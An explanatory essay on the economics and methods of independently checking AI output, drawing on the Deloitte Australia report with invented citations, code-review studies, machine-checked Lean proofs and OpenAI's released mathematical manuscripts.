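# Markets for verifying AI outputs: how third-party checking and certification could work, and what makes them hard

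## What third-party verification of AI is, and why anyone would pay for it

Third-party verification of AI means that someone other than the maker or intended user checks an AI system, its output, or the company behind it. Older markets have long had similar checks, such as accountants' audits of company accounts and laboratory tests of electrical goods. People pay for these checks when buyers can't judge quality themselves. AI has made this problem common because language models write false footnotes as fluently as true ones.

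### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000 (US$290,000), to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the department's system for automating penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, on its website that month. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed that it cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), he knew at once that it was either "the world's best kept secret" or invented by an AI.

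Rudge found up to 20 errors, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. An invented quotation from a Federal Court judge concerned him more than the invented scholarship, because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that it learned of the problem on 22 August, when a journalist sent it a list of suspect references. A deputy secretary asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of that day, and on 8 September she demanded that it return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. The trade publication CFO Dive confirmed a refund of more than A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract.

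Deloitte explained the errors in a letter dated 2 September, which the Department of Finance released. The client had agreed to one use of generative AI, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. At the end of the job, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations. This work produced false references, and Deloitte's reviewers caught only some of them. The firm issued a corrected version on 26 September and maintained that no finding or recommendation had changed.

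A similar dispute followed a year later. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reports that an A$166,000 Deloitte study of a merger between three universities in Western Australia cited sources that do not exist. Guardian Australia also found that the study stated a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. The state government repeated an assurance that the modelling was sound, but asked for a refund. It later suspended Deloitte from most state contracts for three months, according to *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*, a summary of local reporting by the aggregator Head Topics.

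### Three things to check

Rudge checked a single output, a report, to see whether its contents were true. A verifier can instead examine how a system performs in a given use, such as how often a particular model gets citations right when it formats legal reports. Or the verifier can examine the developer's practices, such as how the company tests its models, protects them from theft and decides when to release them.

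Passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the others. Suppose a model gets 99 citations in 100 right, and a tester rightly judges this good enough for drafting. If the model writes a report with 200 citations and its errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. Roughly seven in eight such reports will contain at least one false reference, even though the model passed its test. A flawless report also doesn't prove the system reliable, and it is no evidence of whether the developer can keep hackers away from the model.

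The Australian case had the same structure. The department weighed the risks of an AI tool and approved it for code analysis, but the errors came from a different use. Deloitte had also trained its staff in responsible AI use, kept its in-house AI platform on a private cloud and told people to check every output against the source. An inspector would have approved of much of what Deloitte did as a deployer, rather than a developer, of AI, but the invented books still got through. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, calls this mistake an abstraction error, in which someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

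### The vocabulary of checking

Verification, in the strict sense, is checking whether a stated claim is true, such as "Every work in this reference list exists." Evaluation doesn't require a claim. A laboratory that measures how often a model invents sources is evaluating it, regardless of what the developer has promised. An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported opinion, and it may combine verification with evaluation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard glossary of the testing and certification industry, adds that the parties must fix the criteria before the audit begins so that the auditor knows what information to collect. Audits also differ in depth, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can support.

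Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that something meets a named standard, within a stated scope and period. ISO/IEC notes that such a statement does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee, though buyers tend to read more into a certificate than it states. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards and directs applicants to external certifiers. It does not certify anything itself, although companies advertise themselves as "ISO certified". Accreditation is a formal judgement that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial.

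The trade also sorts checks by who performs them. In first-party checking, the supplier checks its own product or has a consultant do it under the supplier's control. In second-party checking, a buyer or user does the check, or an agent does it on the buyer's behalf. A third-party checker is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. Deloitte's review of its draft was a first-party check. If officials had looked up the footnotes before accepting the report, that would have been a second-party check. Rudge came closest to a third party, though nobody had hired him. Independence in this scheme depends on control and interest, so a verifier can be paid by the supplier and still count as a third party, even though the payment creates an obvious temptation to favor the supplier.

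Several other parties have a stake in the result. The developer, OpenAI in the Australian case, builds the AI system. The deployer, Deloitte in that case, uses it in its own business or service. The end users, here the department's officials, rely on the output. Verifiers do the checking, and accreditors vouch for the verifiers. An insurer that covers losses from AI errors may ask for a check before it sells a policy, to learn how likely those errors are. A regulator can require checks or, in some recent legislative schemes, license private "independent verification organisations" to do them. One firm can hold two of these roles at once, as Deloitte did when it deployed AI in a job for which the department had hired it as a verifier.

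### Why a market needs checkers

*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, is the classic account of trade under hidden quality. It discusses used cars, whose sellers know more about them than the buyers do. The argument also applies to AI-assisted reports. In the invented figures below, three firms offer reports that look alike.

| Firm | Cost of producing the report | Worth to the buyer |
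|---|---|---|
| Checks every claim | $90,000 | $120,000 |
| Checks a sample | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Checks nothing | $20,000 | $30,000 |

Each of these reports is worth more to the buyer than it costs to make. If buyers could tell them apart, all three would sell, for a combined gain of $60,000. But if buyers know only the mix, a sensible buyer offers no more than the average worth, about $76,700. That does not cover the costs of the firm that checks everything, so that firm withdraws. Buyers work this out and lower their offer to the average of the remaining two, $55,000, so the firm that checks a sample withdraws as well. Only the unchecked report is left, at $30,000 or less, and $50,000 of the possible gain is lost. Economists call this adverse selection, where a price based on average quality drives out the sellers whose quality is above average.

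Now suppose a trustworthy verifier offers to grade any report for $10,000. The careful firm can sell its report for $120,000 and keep $20,000 after the fee and its costs. The firm that checks a sample keeps $10,000 after its own fee and costs. The third firm doesn't buy a grade, since it would only confirm what buyers will assume about an ungraded report. The total gain after fees rises from $10,000 to $40,000. The careful firm would have paid up to $30,000 for its grade, and that willingness to pay is the economic basis of a verification market.

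Real markets seldom unravel so completely. Akerlof himself pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that limit the process, and Deloitte's clients had a famous brand and a final instalment to reclaim. The same pressure may operate among AI developers. Brundage and colleagues argue that careful developers spend more on safety while less careful ones make similar claims for less money, and that audits would let buyers see the difference. This argument rests on incentives rather than measured prices, but the mechanism is plausible wherever safety claims are easy to make. They add a more practical reason to pay, which is that one shared assessment can spare the many customers of an AI system from each investigating it themselves. The saving is smaller for a commissioned report, which may have a single buyer.

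The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Market Development* (2024) similarly argues that certificates could enlarge the market for trustworthy AI by closing information gaps, and cites the Energy Star label for efficient appliances as a model. Appliance efficiency is easier to certify, however, because a laboratory can measure the electricity a refrigerator uses, and no comparable measurement exists for trustworthiness.

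### Quality that stays hidden after use

Akerlof's car buyer eventually finds out whether the car is bad, because bad cars break down. Economists call goods like this experience goods. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni described goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after ordinary use and could learn only by paying for further information. These are now called credence goods. Darby and Karni used surgery as an example, because a patient who has lost an appendix feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased.

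Much AI output is at least partly of this kind. Anyone who runs a program can see it crash, but a security hole in the same program may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. The false references in the Deloitte report were public, and seven weeks passed between the date on the report and the journalist's enquiry. To find a false footnote, someone has to look for the source it cites. The report's recommendations are even harder to check, because the department may never learn whether different advice would have served it better.

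When quality is hidden in this way, sellers are under less pressure to maintain it, because a client who never discovers the flaw in one report has no reason to go elsewhere for the next. Clients therefore rely on outward signs of care. A long list of precise references once suggested that somebody had spent time on research, but a model can now produce one in seconds. Rudge told the Associated Press that Deloitte had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", citing it without reading it.

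### The check is a credence good too

The same difficulty applies to verification itself. A pass can mean that the verifier checked carefully and found nothing, or that it hardly checked, and a buyer cannot tell which from the certificate. Suppose two verifiers each check the same 100 reports, 20 of them defective, and neither ever rejects a sound one. The careful verifier catches 18 of the defective reports and passes 82, of which 2 are defective, while the careless verifier catches 2 and passes 98, of which 18 are defective. A verifier's track record is only limited help to the buyer. If only one in ten missed defects ever comes to light, the careless verifier still has about a 15% chance of a spotless record after all 100 jobs.

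Akerlof's argument also applies to the verifiers. A careful check costs more than a cursory one, so if buyers value the two certificates equally, careful verifiers lose business to cheaper ones. The firm that checks nothing gains the most from a false pass, because it could sell a report that cost it $20,000 for up to $120,000. Once buyers suspect false passes, they discount every certificate, including the honest ones. NTIA puts the problem more mildly, naming legitimacy and credibility as a major challenge for any AI certification programme. Accreditation helps if the accreditor is diligent, but outsiders have trouble judging that too.

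The department in Canberra had bought such a check. Deloitte's deliverables included a formal Statement of Assurance about the welfare system, but the client could not see how carefully the firm had worked. The firm's later explanations leave this unclear. In its September letter, Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and missed some errors. In its *Apology* (2025), which its chief executive sent to the department on 14 October, the firm conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts can be true if staff did a review that fell short of the firm's own rules, but an outsider cannot tell how far short it fell.

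Established auditors present the same puzzle. The Straits Times' *Australian regulator finds more suspected audit misconduct at Big Four firms* (2026) covers a review by Australia's corporate regulator of 558 internal complaints about audits at KPMG, PwC, Deloitte and EY. The regulator found that 35 of them raised questions about how the firm had conducted a statutory audit or used confidential client information. The most common concern was that staff had falsified audit work, documented it inaccurately or recorded it without adequate evidence. These are counts of complaints, so they don't show what share of audits were bad. The regulator had to order the firms to hand over internal documents to learn this, which an investor reading a signed audit opinion cannot do.

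## Deciding whether an outside check is worth its price

A check is worth buying when its price per output is less than the product of the error rate, the loss per error, and the share of errors it catches. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 software changes for a company, 2% of them contain a serious fault, and each fault that goes live costs $5,000. Unchecked, the 20 faults would cost $100,000. A check that catches 90% of them saves $90,000, or $90 per change, so it is worth buying at any price below $90 per change.

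If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the same check saves only $22.50 per change. Checking all 1,000 changes at $40 each would cost $40,000 and avoid $22,500 of losses. At $40 per check, checking every change breaks even at an error rate of about 0.9%.

The company may still gain by checking only the riskiest changes. Suppose 200 of the changes touch the payment code and contain four of the five faults. Checking those 200 costs $8,000 and saves $18,000, while checking each of the other 800 is worth less than $6. Selective checking works only if the company can tell in advance where the faults are likely to be.

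The rule also applies to each extra step of a check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) is a formal model of workers who hand tasks to AI. In it, the cost of detection can rise increasingly steeply, because early checks find the obvious errors and later ones require recalculation or an expert. At the 2% error rate, suppose a quick read costs $10 and catches half the faults, while a full review costs $60 and catches 90%. The company should stop at the quick read, which saves $50. Going on to the full review would cost another $50 and save only another $40, even though the review's total saving of $90 exceeds its $60 cost. The model also includes the cost of redoing faulty work. If each repair costs $500, a caught fault saves $4,500, and the most the company should pay for the 90% check drops from $90 to $81.

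Buyers rarely know how often the AI makes errors or what share of them the checker catches. They can estimate the error rate by paying for a thorough check of a random sample, and the catch rate by slipping known errors into a batch and counting how many the checker finds. Small samples can mislead, though. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no errors.

### Costs and losses that the rule omits

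False alarms cost money because somebody has to investigate them. If the check wrongly flags 10% of sound changes and each alarm takes $200 of staff time to settle, the alarms cost nearly $20 per change. The company's limit falls from $90 to about $70 at the 2% error rate. At 0.5% it falls from $22.50 to less than $3, because almost all the alarms are false. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes a real case from May 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and the maintainers' review upheld only one.

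Waiting for a reviewer delays sound work as well as faulty work. If the delay costs $15 per change, the company should subtract the full $15 from the most it would pay for a check, however few faults there are.

An average loss can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose 99 faults in 100 are harmless and the hundredth costs $500,000. The average is still $5,000, but a batch with 20 faults has about an 18% chance of containing at least one that costs $500,000. A firm that could not survive that loss should pay more than $90 to avoid it. The firm may also wrongly conclude from experience that it doesn't need checks, since about four batches in five will cause no loss even without one.

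Finally, a buyer usually counts only its own losses. If the company bears $1,000 of each $5,000 loss and its customers bear the rest, the most it will pay for a check is $18. It will refuse a $40 check that would save the company and its customers $90 in total. The Deloitte report carried a similar risk, because bad advice about automated welfare penalties could harm welfare recipients, who had no part in the contract.

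### Why human checking might stay scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that deciding whether to pay for an outside check will become harder as AI improves, because the cost of producing work falls faster than the cost of checking it. They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost to verify is an expert's wage, times the delay before anyone can tell whether the work was right, divided by the expert's experience.

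The delay before the result is known can be milliseconds for a programming error or years for a venture capital investment. This delay raises the cost of a check even if the expert spends little time on it, because whoever approves the work remains answerable for it until the result is known. Experience lowers the cost by letting an expert foresee the result. But experienced people also earn higher wages, and if wages rise faster with experience than speed does, their checks become more expensive.

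Firms automate a task when the machine costs less than a worker's wage. They can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than a "verification budget", which works like the buyer's limit above. Tasks that pass both tests are safe to automate. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone".

Suppose AI can cheaply do 40% of tasks and people can affordably check 50%, with the checkable tasks spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Then 20% of all tasks are automated and checkable, and another 20% are automated but not checkable. If computing power doubles, AI can do 80% of tasks and both shares rise to 40%, so useful output doubles along with the amount of AI work that nobody can afford to check.

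The paper also describes how the supply of checkers could shrink. People gain the experience to check work by doing that kind of work, often in junior jobs. In the model, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If AI halves the routine work and nobody adds practice, the stock eventually halves, and at a fixed wage the cost of checking doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". Experts also make the problem worse, because their corrections become training data for the systems that will replace them.

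Firms will check samples instead of everything, and will use scarce experts mainly where failures carry legal or financial penalties. They will deploy unchecked work where somebody else bears the harm. Expert checking may end up with a few large firms that can afford to pay when their checks are wrong.

These predictions come from a model whose two costs Catalini and colleagues don't estimate from data. They take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given. They also assume, rather than derive, that people do less routine work as AI does more, and they only sketch the predictions about markets for checking. Their evidence comes from other studies, including a 2025 finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16%, relative to other workers, in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the missing junior loop, but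 a fall in employment doesn't show that there will be fewer competent checkers in ten years.

The claim of scarcity also depends partly on a definition. In this model, once a check becomes measurable, as when a program either passes an automated test or fails it, it counts as machine work and no longer as verification, so the verification that remains is slow and human by definition. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let AI check AI at a cost that falls with computing power, but they assume that the checker shares many blind spots with the AI whose work it checks, which makes the savings largely illusory. Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, that such checks create a false sense of confidence. Whether checking stays scarce depends on how much these shared blind spots reduce the savings, which the paper does not measure.

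### What one company did when its output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company in this position. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software firm told engineers to double their completed code changes within a year by using AI. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits. The study analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months as a comparison group.

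Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI. Their main estimate is a 46% increase, but the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. The effect on reviewers is easier to see, since the company's total volume of changes grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold.

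| Measure | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer | 1 (baseline) | 2.0 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Proposed changes that the company accepted | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for author, month and size.

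He et al. treat the acceptance rate as essentially flat. That rate is weak evidence of quality, because the reviewers who decide what to accept had become less thorough. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change is better evidence, since developers undo work that visibly breaks something. That share did not rise. Developers who submitted AI-written changes went on to submit more bug fixes within a week, but they also submitted more new features, by almost the same margin, so the increase in fixes was not disproportionate.

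These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They can't rule out hidden security holes or code that will be hard to maintain, because developers don't reverse a change over a flaw until someone finds it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, and the data don't show whether the bugs were old or new. The company may also have labelled its safer changes as AI-written more often.

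The company did ration human attention, as Catalini and colleagues predict. Open-source projects show a similar pattern, and *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people and AI write together in them close without an explicit review. People may also need longer to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds, though He and colleagues found no such increase.

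### Whether AI makes checking cheap too

The company had replaced some human reviews with AI reviews, so the quality of its checking depends on how good the AI reviews are. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed, but the AI reviewers were not told that a bug was there. The best reviewer named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that had escaped the original human review, so it does not always miss the same bugs as people.

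This is the strongest evidence here against permanent scarcity. It is weaker evidence about shared blind spots, because the sample goes back to 2015 and includes much code from before AI agents wrote software. The main score also counts bugs found but not false alarms.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models each review 90 AI-written code changes at three levels of effort. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of those 55. The sample is hard, and for 32 of the 55 the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. The experiment had no human-written code for comparison, so it can't show whether shared blind spots caused the misses. Two of the paper's authors work for a company that makes an AI review tool.

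The largest model cost about nine cents per review and the smallest about half a cent. Under the buyer's rule, even a weak check is well worth nine cents. With a 2% error rate and a $5,000 loss per error, catching half the faults saves $50 per change. But the models also rejected sound changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. If settling each false alarm takes $200 of human time, that adds about $17 per change, nearly 200 times the price of the AI review.

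The AI review also reduces the value of a later expert review. Ten faults remain in the 1,000 changes instead of 20, so an expert who catches 90% of them saves $45 per change instead of $90. If the remaining faults are the hardest to see, the expert will catch a smaller share and save even less. Cheap AI checks can therefore lower the demand for expert ones even when the AI misses half the faults.

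Spending more on AI does not always improve results much. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, greater reasoning effort raised a model's catch rate from 36% to 57% but multiplied the cost by 23. Instructions to explore the code more widely improved results by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%.

Software may be an unusually favorable case, because a reviewer can run the code. There are hints of similar gains in science. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some praised the AI for inspecting the papers' code, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened it. These are individual comments, not a measured catch rate, but they show that AI can make it practical to run checks that people used to skip. On present evidence, finding possible faults is getting cheaper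 where software can do the searching, but deciding which ones are real still takes scarce human time.

### Checking in-house or hiring an outsider

An outside verifier can share fixed costs among its clients. Suppose a good testing system costs $200,000 to build and $10 per change to run. A company with 1,000 changes would pay $210 per change if it built its own, which is above its $90 limit. It would need at least 2,500 changes to bring the cost down to that limit. A verifier serving 50 companies with 1,000 changes each could cover its costs at $14 per change.

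Sharing helps even more when many people rely on the same output, as with an AI system that has many customers. It also helps with scientific papers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that every reader who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument. Few people read a company's private code, so the saving there has to come from shared tools and staff.

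It is less clear whether the need for expertise favors in-house or outside checking. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) applies the economist Oliver Williamson's theory of when firms should do work themselves instead of buying it. It argues that markets cannot easily solve the problem of checking AI output, because the work needs specialised knowledge, failures are unpredictable and the need recurs constantly. Unpredictable failures and recurring need do favor an in-house team, since it is hard to write a contract for faults nobody can describe in advance. Specialised knowledge is a weaker reason. Williamson was concerned with assets that lose their value outside one business relationship, but a doctor who can spot a wrong drug dose in one hospital can do so in another. An outsider who works for many clients may even know more about how AI systems fail.

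In-house checkers have more context than outsiders. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on 800 changes from one large company's private code, the AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because far more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. A human outsider would also start without that knowledge. Confidentiality can make this worse. If a client removes sensitive material and the outsider's catch rate drops from 90% to 60%, the check is worth $60 instead of $90, before counting the risk of a leak.

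An outside verifier has the advantage of independence. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* treats the worker and the institution as having separate interests, because the worker bears the effort of checking while the institution also cares about the quality of the result. An employee with a deadline may therefore check less than the employer wants. An outside verifier doesn't share that deadline, although it may want to please whoever pays it.

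The value of an independent check depends on who needs to believe the result. A company that wants fewer faults in software for its own use can rely on its own reviewers and hire an outsider for the riskiest changes. But if it sells the software, it has to convince strangers, so it may gain even from an outside check that finds no faults, like the careful firm that paid to have its report graded.

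## Checking a piece of AI work: proofs, tests, experts and AI reviewers

Methods of checking AI work differ in how much they cost and how many errors they catch. The most mechanical is formal proof, in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Software tests are nearly as mechanical, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to try. Most written reports can't be checked either way, so the buyer has to rely on the judgement of a human expert or another AI.

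### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical reasoning. Much recent work on AI mathematics uses one called Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended. The user writes a theorem in Lean's language and then a proof in very small steps. A short piece of code called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. An author can get past a missing step by marking it "sorry", a placeholder meant for drafts, or by adding a new axiom that supplies it, so anyone who relies on a Lean proof should search it for both.

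A completed proof shows that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the axioms. It is the strongest check in this section because it covers every case and doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

The kernel is software, though, and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof gave no counterexample, and he soon found that the same technique could make Lean accept a plain contradiction. Another researcher reduced the fault to a short example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers released a repaired version the same day, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), a Chinese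 news report. The usual defence is to run a proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

That defence mattered in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the spacing of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone can read. News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* (2026) reports that Lean's maintainers confirmed the next day that the formal theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis and that both Lean's kernel and independent checkers accepted the proof.

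Most of the cost of a formal proof comes from translating ordinary mathematics into Lean. This used to take experts a long time, and AI did it badly until recently. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a May 2026 paper in which Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks, but the translations were full of errors. In September Anthropic used a swarm of AI agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts judged that this translation worked. By 9 November Anthropic said it could do the same job in 30 hours. A translation that fast can still be expensive, because a swarm can use a great deal of computing in 30 hours.

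The method also needs a claim that someone can write in a formal language, which is possible for mathematics and for some properties of software. Nobody could use Lean to prove that the Deloitte report gave the Australian government good advice, because "good advice" can't be defined formally.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased AI model. They covered 372 families of related results, out of roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

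Two months earlier, OpenAI had released ten results, all with complete Lean proofs, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported. In the October release, by contrast, Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, or about 156 of the 372. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted only 127. On either count, most of the results had no complete machine check at publication, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of these might contain errors.

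Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. The sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two other papers had borrowed from it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If Infobae's account is correct, OpenAI's own checking missed an error that outsiders found almost at once.

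The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts. That is only a minimum for the error rate, because nobody had read all of them in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A result that relies on other unconfirmed results is riskier than it looks on its own. One manuscript claims to settle Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its proof relies on two other results from the same release that nobody has confirmed. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

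Other results have held up better. One 199-page manuscript proves a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis and came with a Lean proof. An outsider has since reproduced the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so mathematicians can confirm what the theorem claims without reading the manuscript.

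### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Lean checks whether a proof matches its formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what the author meant. The ternary Goldbach conjecture, for example, holds that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. If a translator forgets to require that the three numbers be prime, Lean will accept a trivial proof, because 7 = 1 + 1 + 5 and every other odd number can be split the same way. The mistake can also be in a definition, as when the statement mentions primes but another file defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number qualifies. In both cases the proof is valid, but a verifier who relied on it to certify the original conjecture would be giving a false pass.

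Something close to this happened with the October manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, examined 290 theorems that came with Lean code. He wrote that for around 38 of them, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard called this corollary an impressive achievement in itself and pointed out that OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem. But a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper may easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

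A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem by a different route from the written proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean proof may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who plans to build on the written argument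 has to check that argument separately.

Mathematical prose is often ambiguous, and Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve even the halting problem, so no automatic translator can be perfect for all mathematical texts. Experts can still compare nine lines of Lean with the theorem they are supposed to express.

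An announcement can also claim more than the formal theorem establishes. On 26 October OpenAI said it had proved part of another prize problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics site, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the problem does not accept this kind without proof of further properties. This is one critic's reading, and it disputes OpenAI's description of the theorem rather than Lean's check of the proof.

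Finally, a correct theorem may not be new. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. All ten had complete Lean proofs, but Lean can't check whether earlier work was properly credited.

### Tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Running thousands of tests costs very little, so most of the money goes into writing them and deciding what the right answers are. Passing a test shows that the program behaved as expected on that input, but it may still fail on others. For example, a program that calculates the days between two dates may pass 50 tests and still fail on 29 February if none of the tests included a leap year.

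Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, and AI companies long used it to compare their models. A model's solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 problems, because flawed tests are one reason models often fail a problem.

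The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized a published solution can pass without being able to solve a similar new problem. The benchmark could therefore understate models' ability on some problems and overstate it on others.

For someone checking a single program, tests that are too easy may be a bigger danger than tests that reject correct programs. The experiment by Shen and colleagues showed that a change can pass the standard tests and still fail stricter ones. A buyer can reduce both kinds of error by having someone other than the producer write the tests, keeping some of them secret, and checking why a program failed before rejecting it.

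### Expert review

Experts can judge things that neither a proof nor a test covers, such as whether a study asks a sensible question and whether its evidence supports its conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with a different company's model led to a similar outcome.

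Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The original authors had worked on the same questions, so they knew the subject better than most reviewers would, but they may also have preferred their own approach. Even so, working code was not enough to convince them that the research was good.

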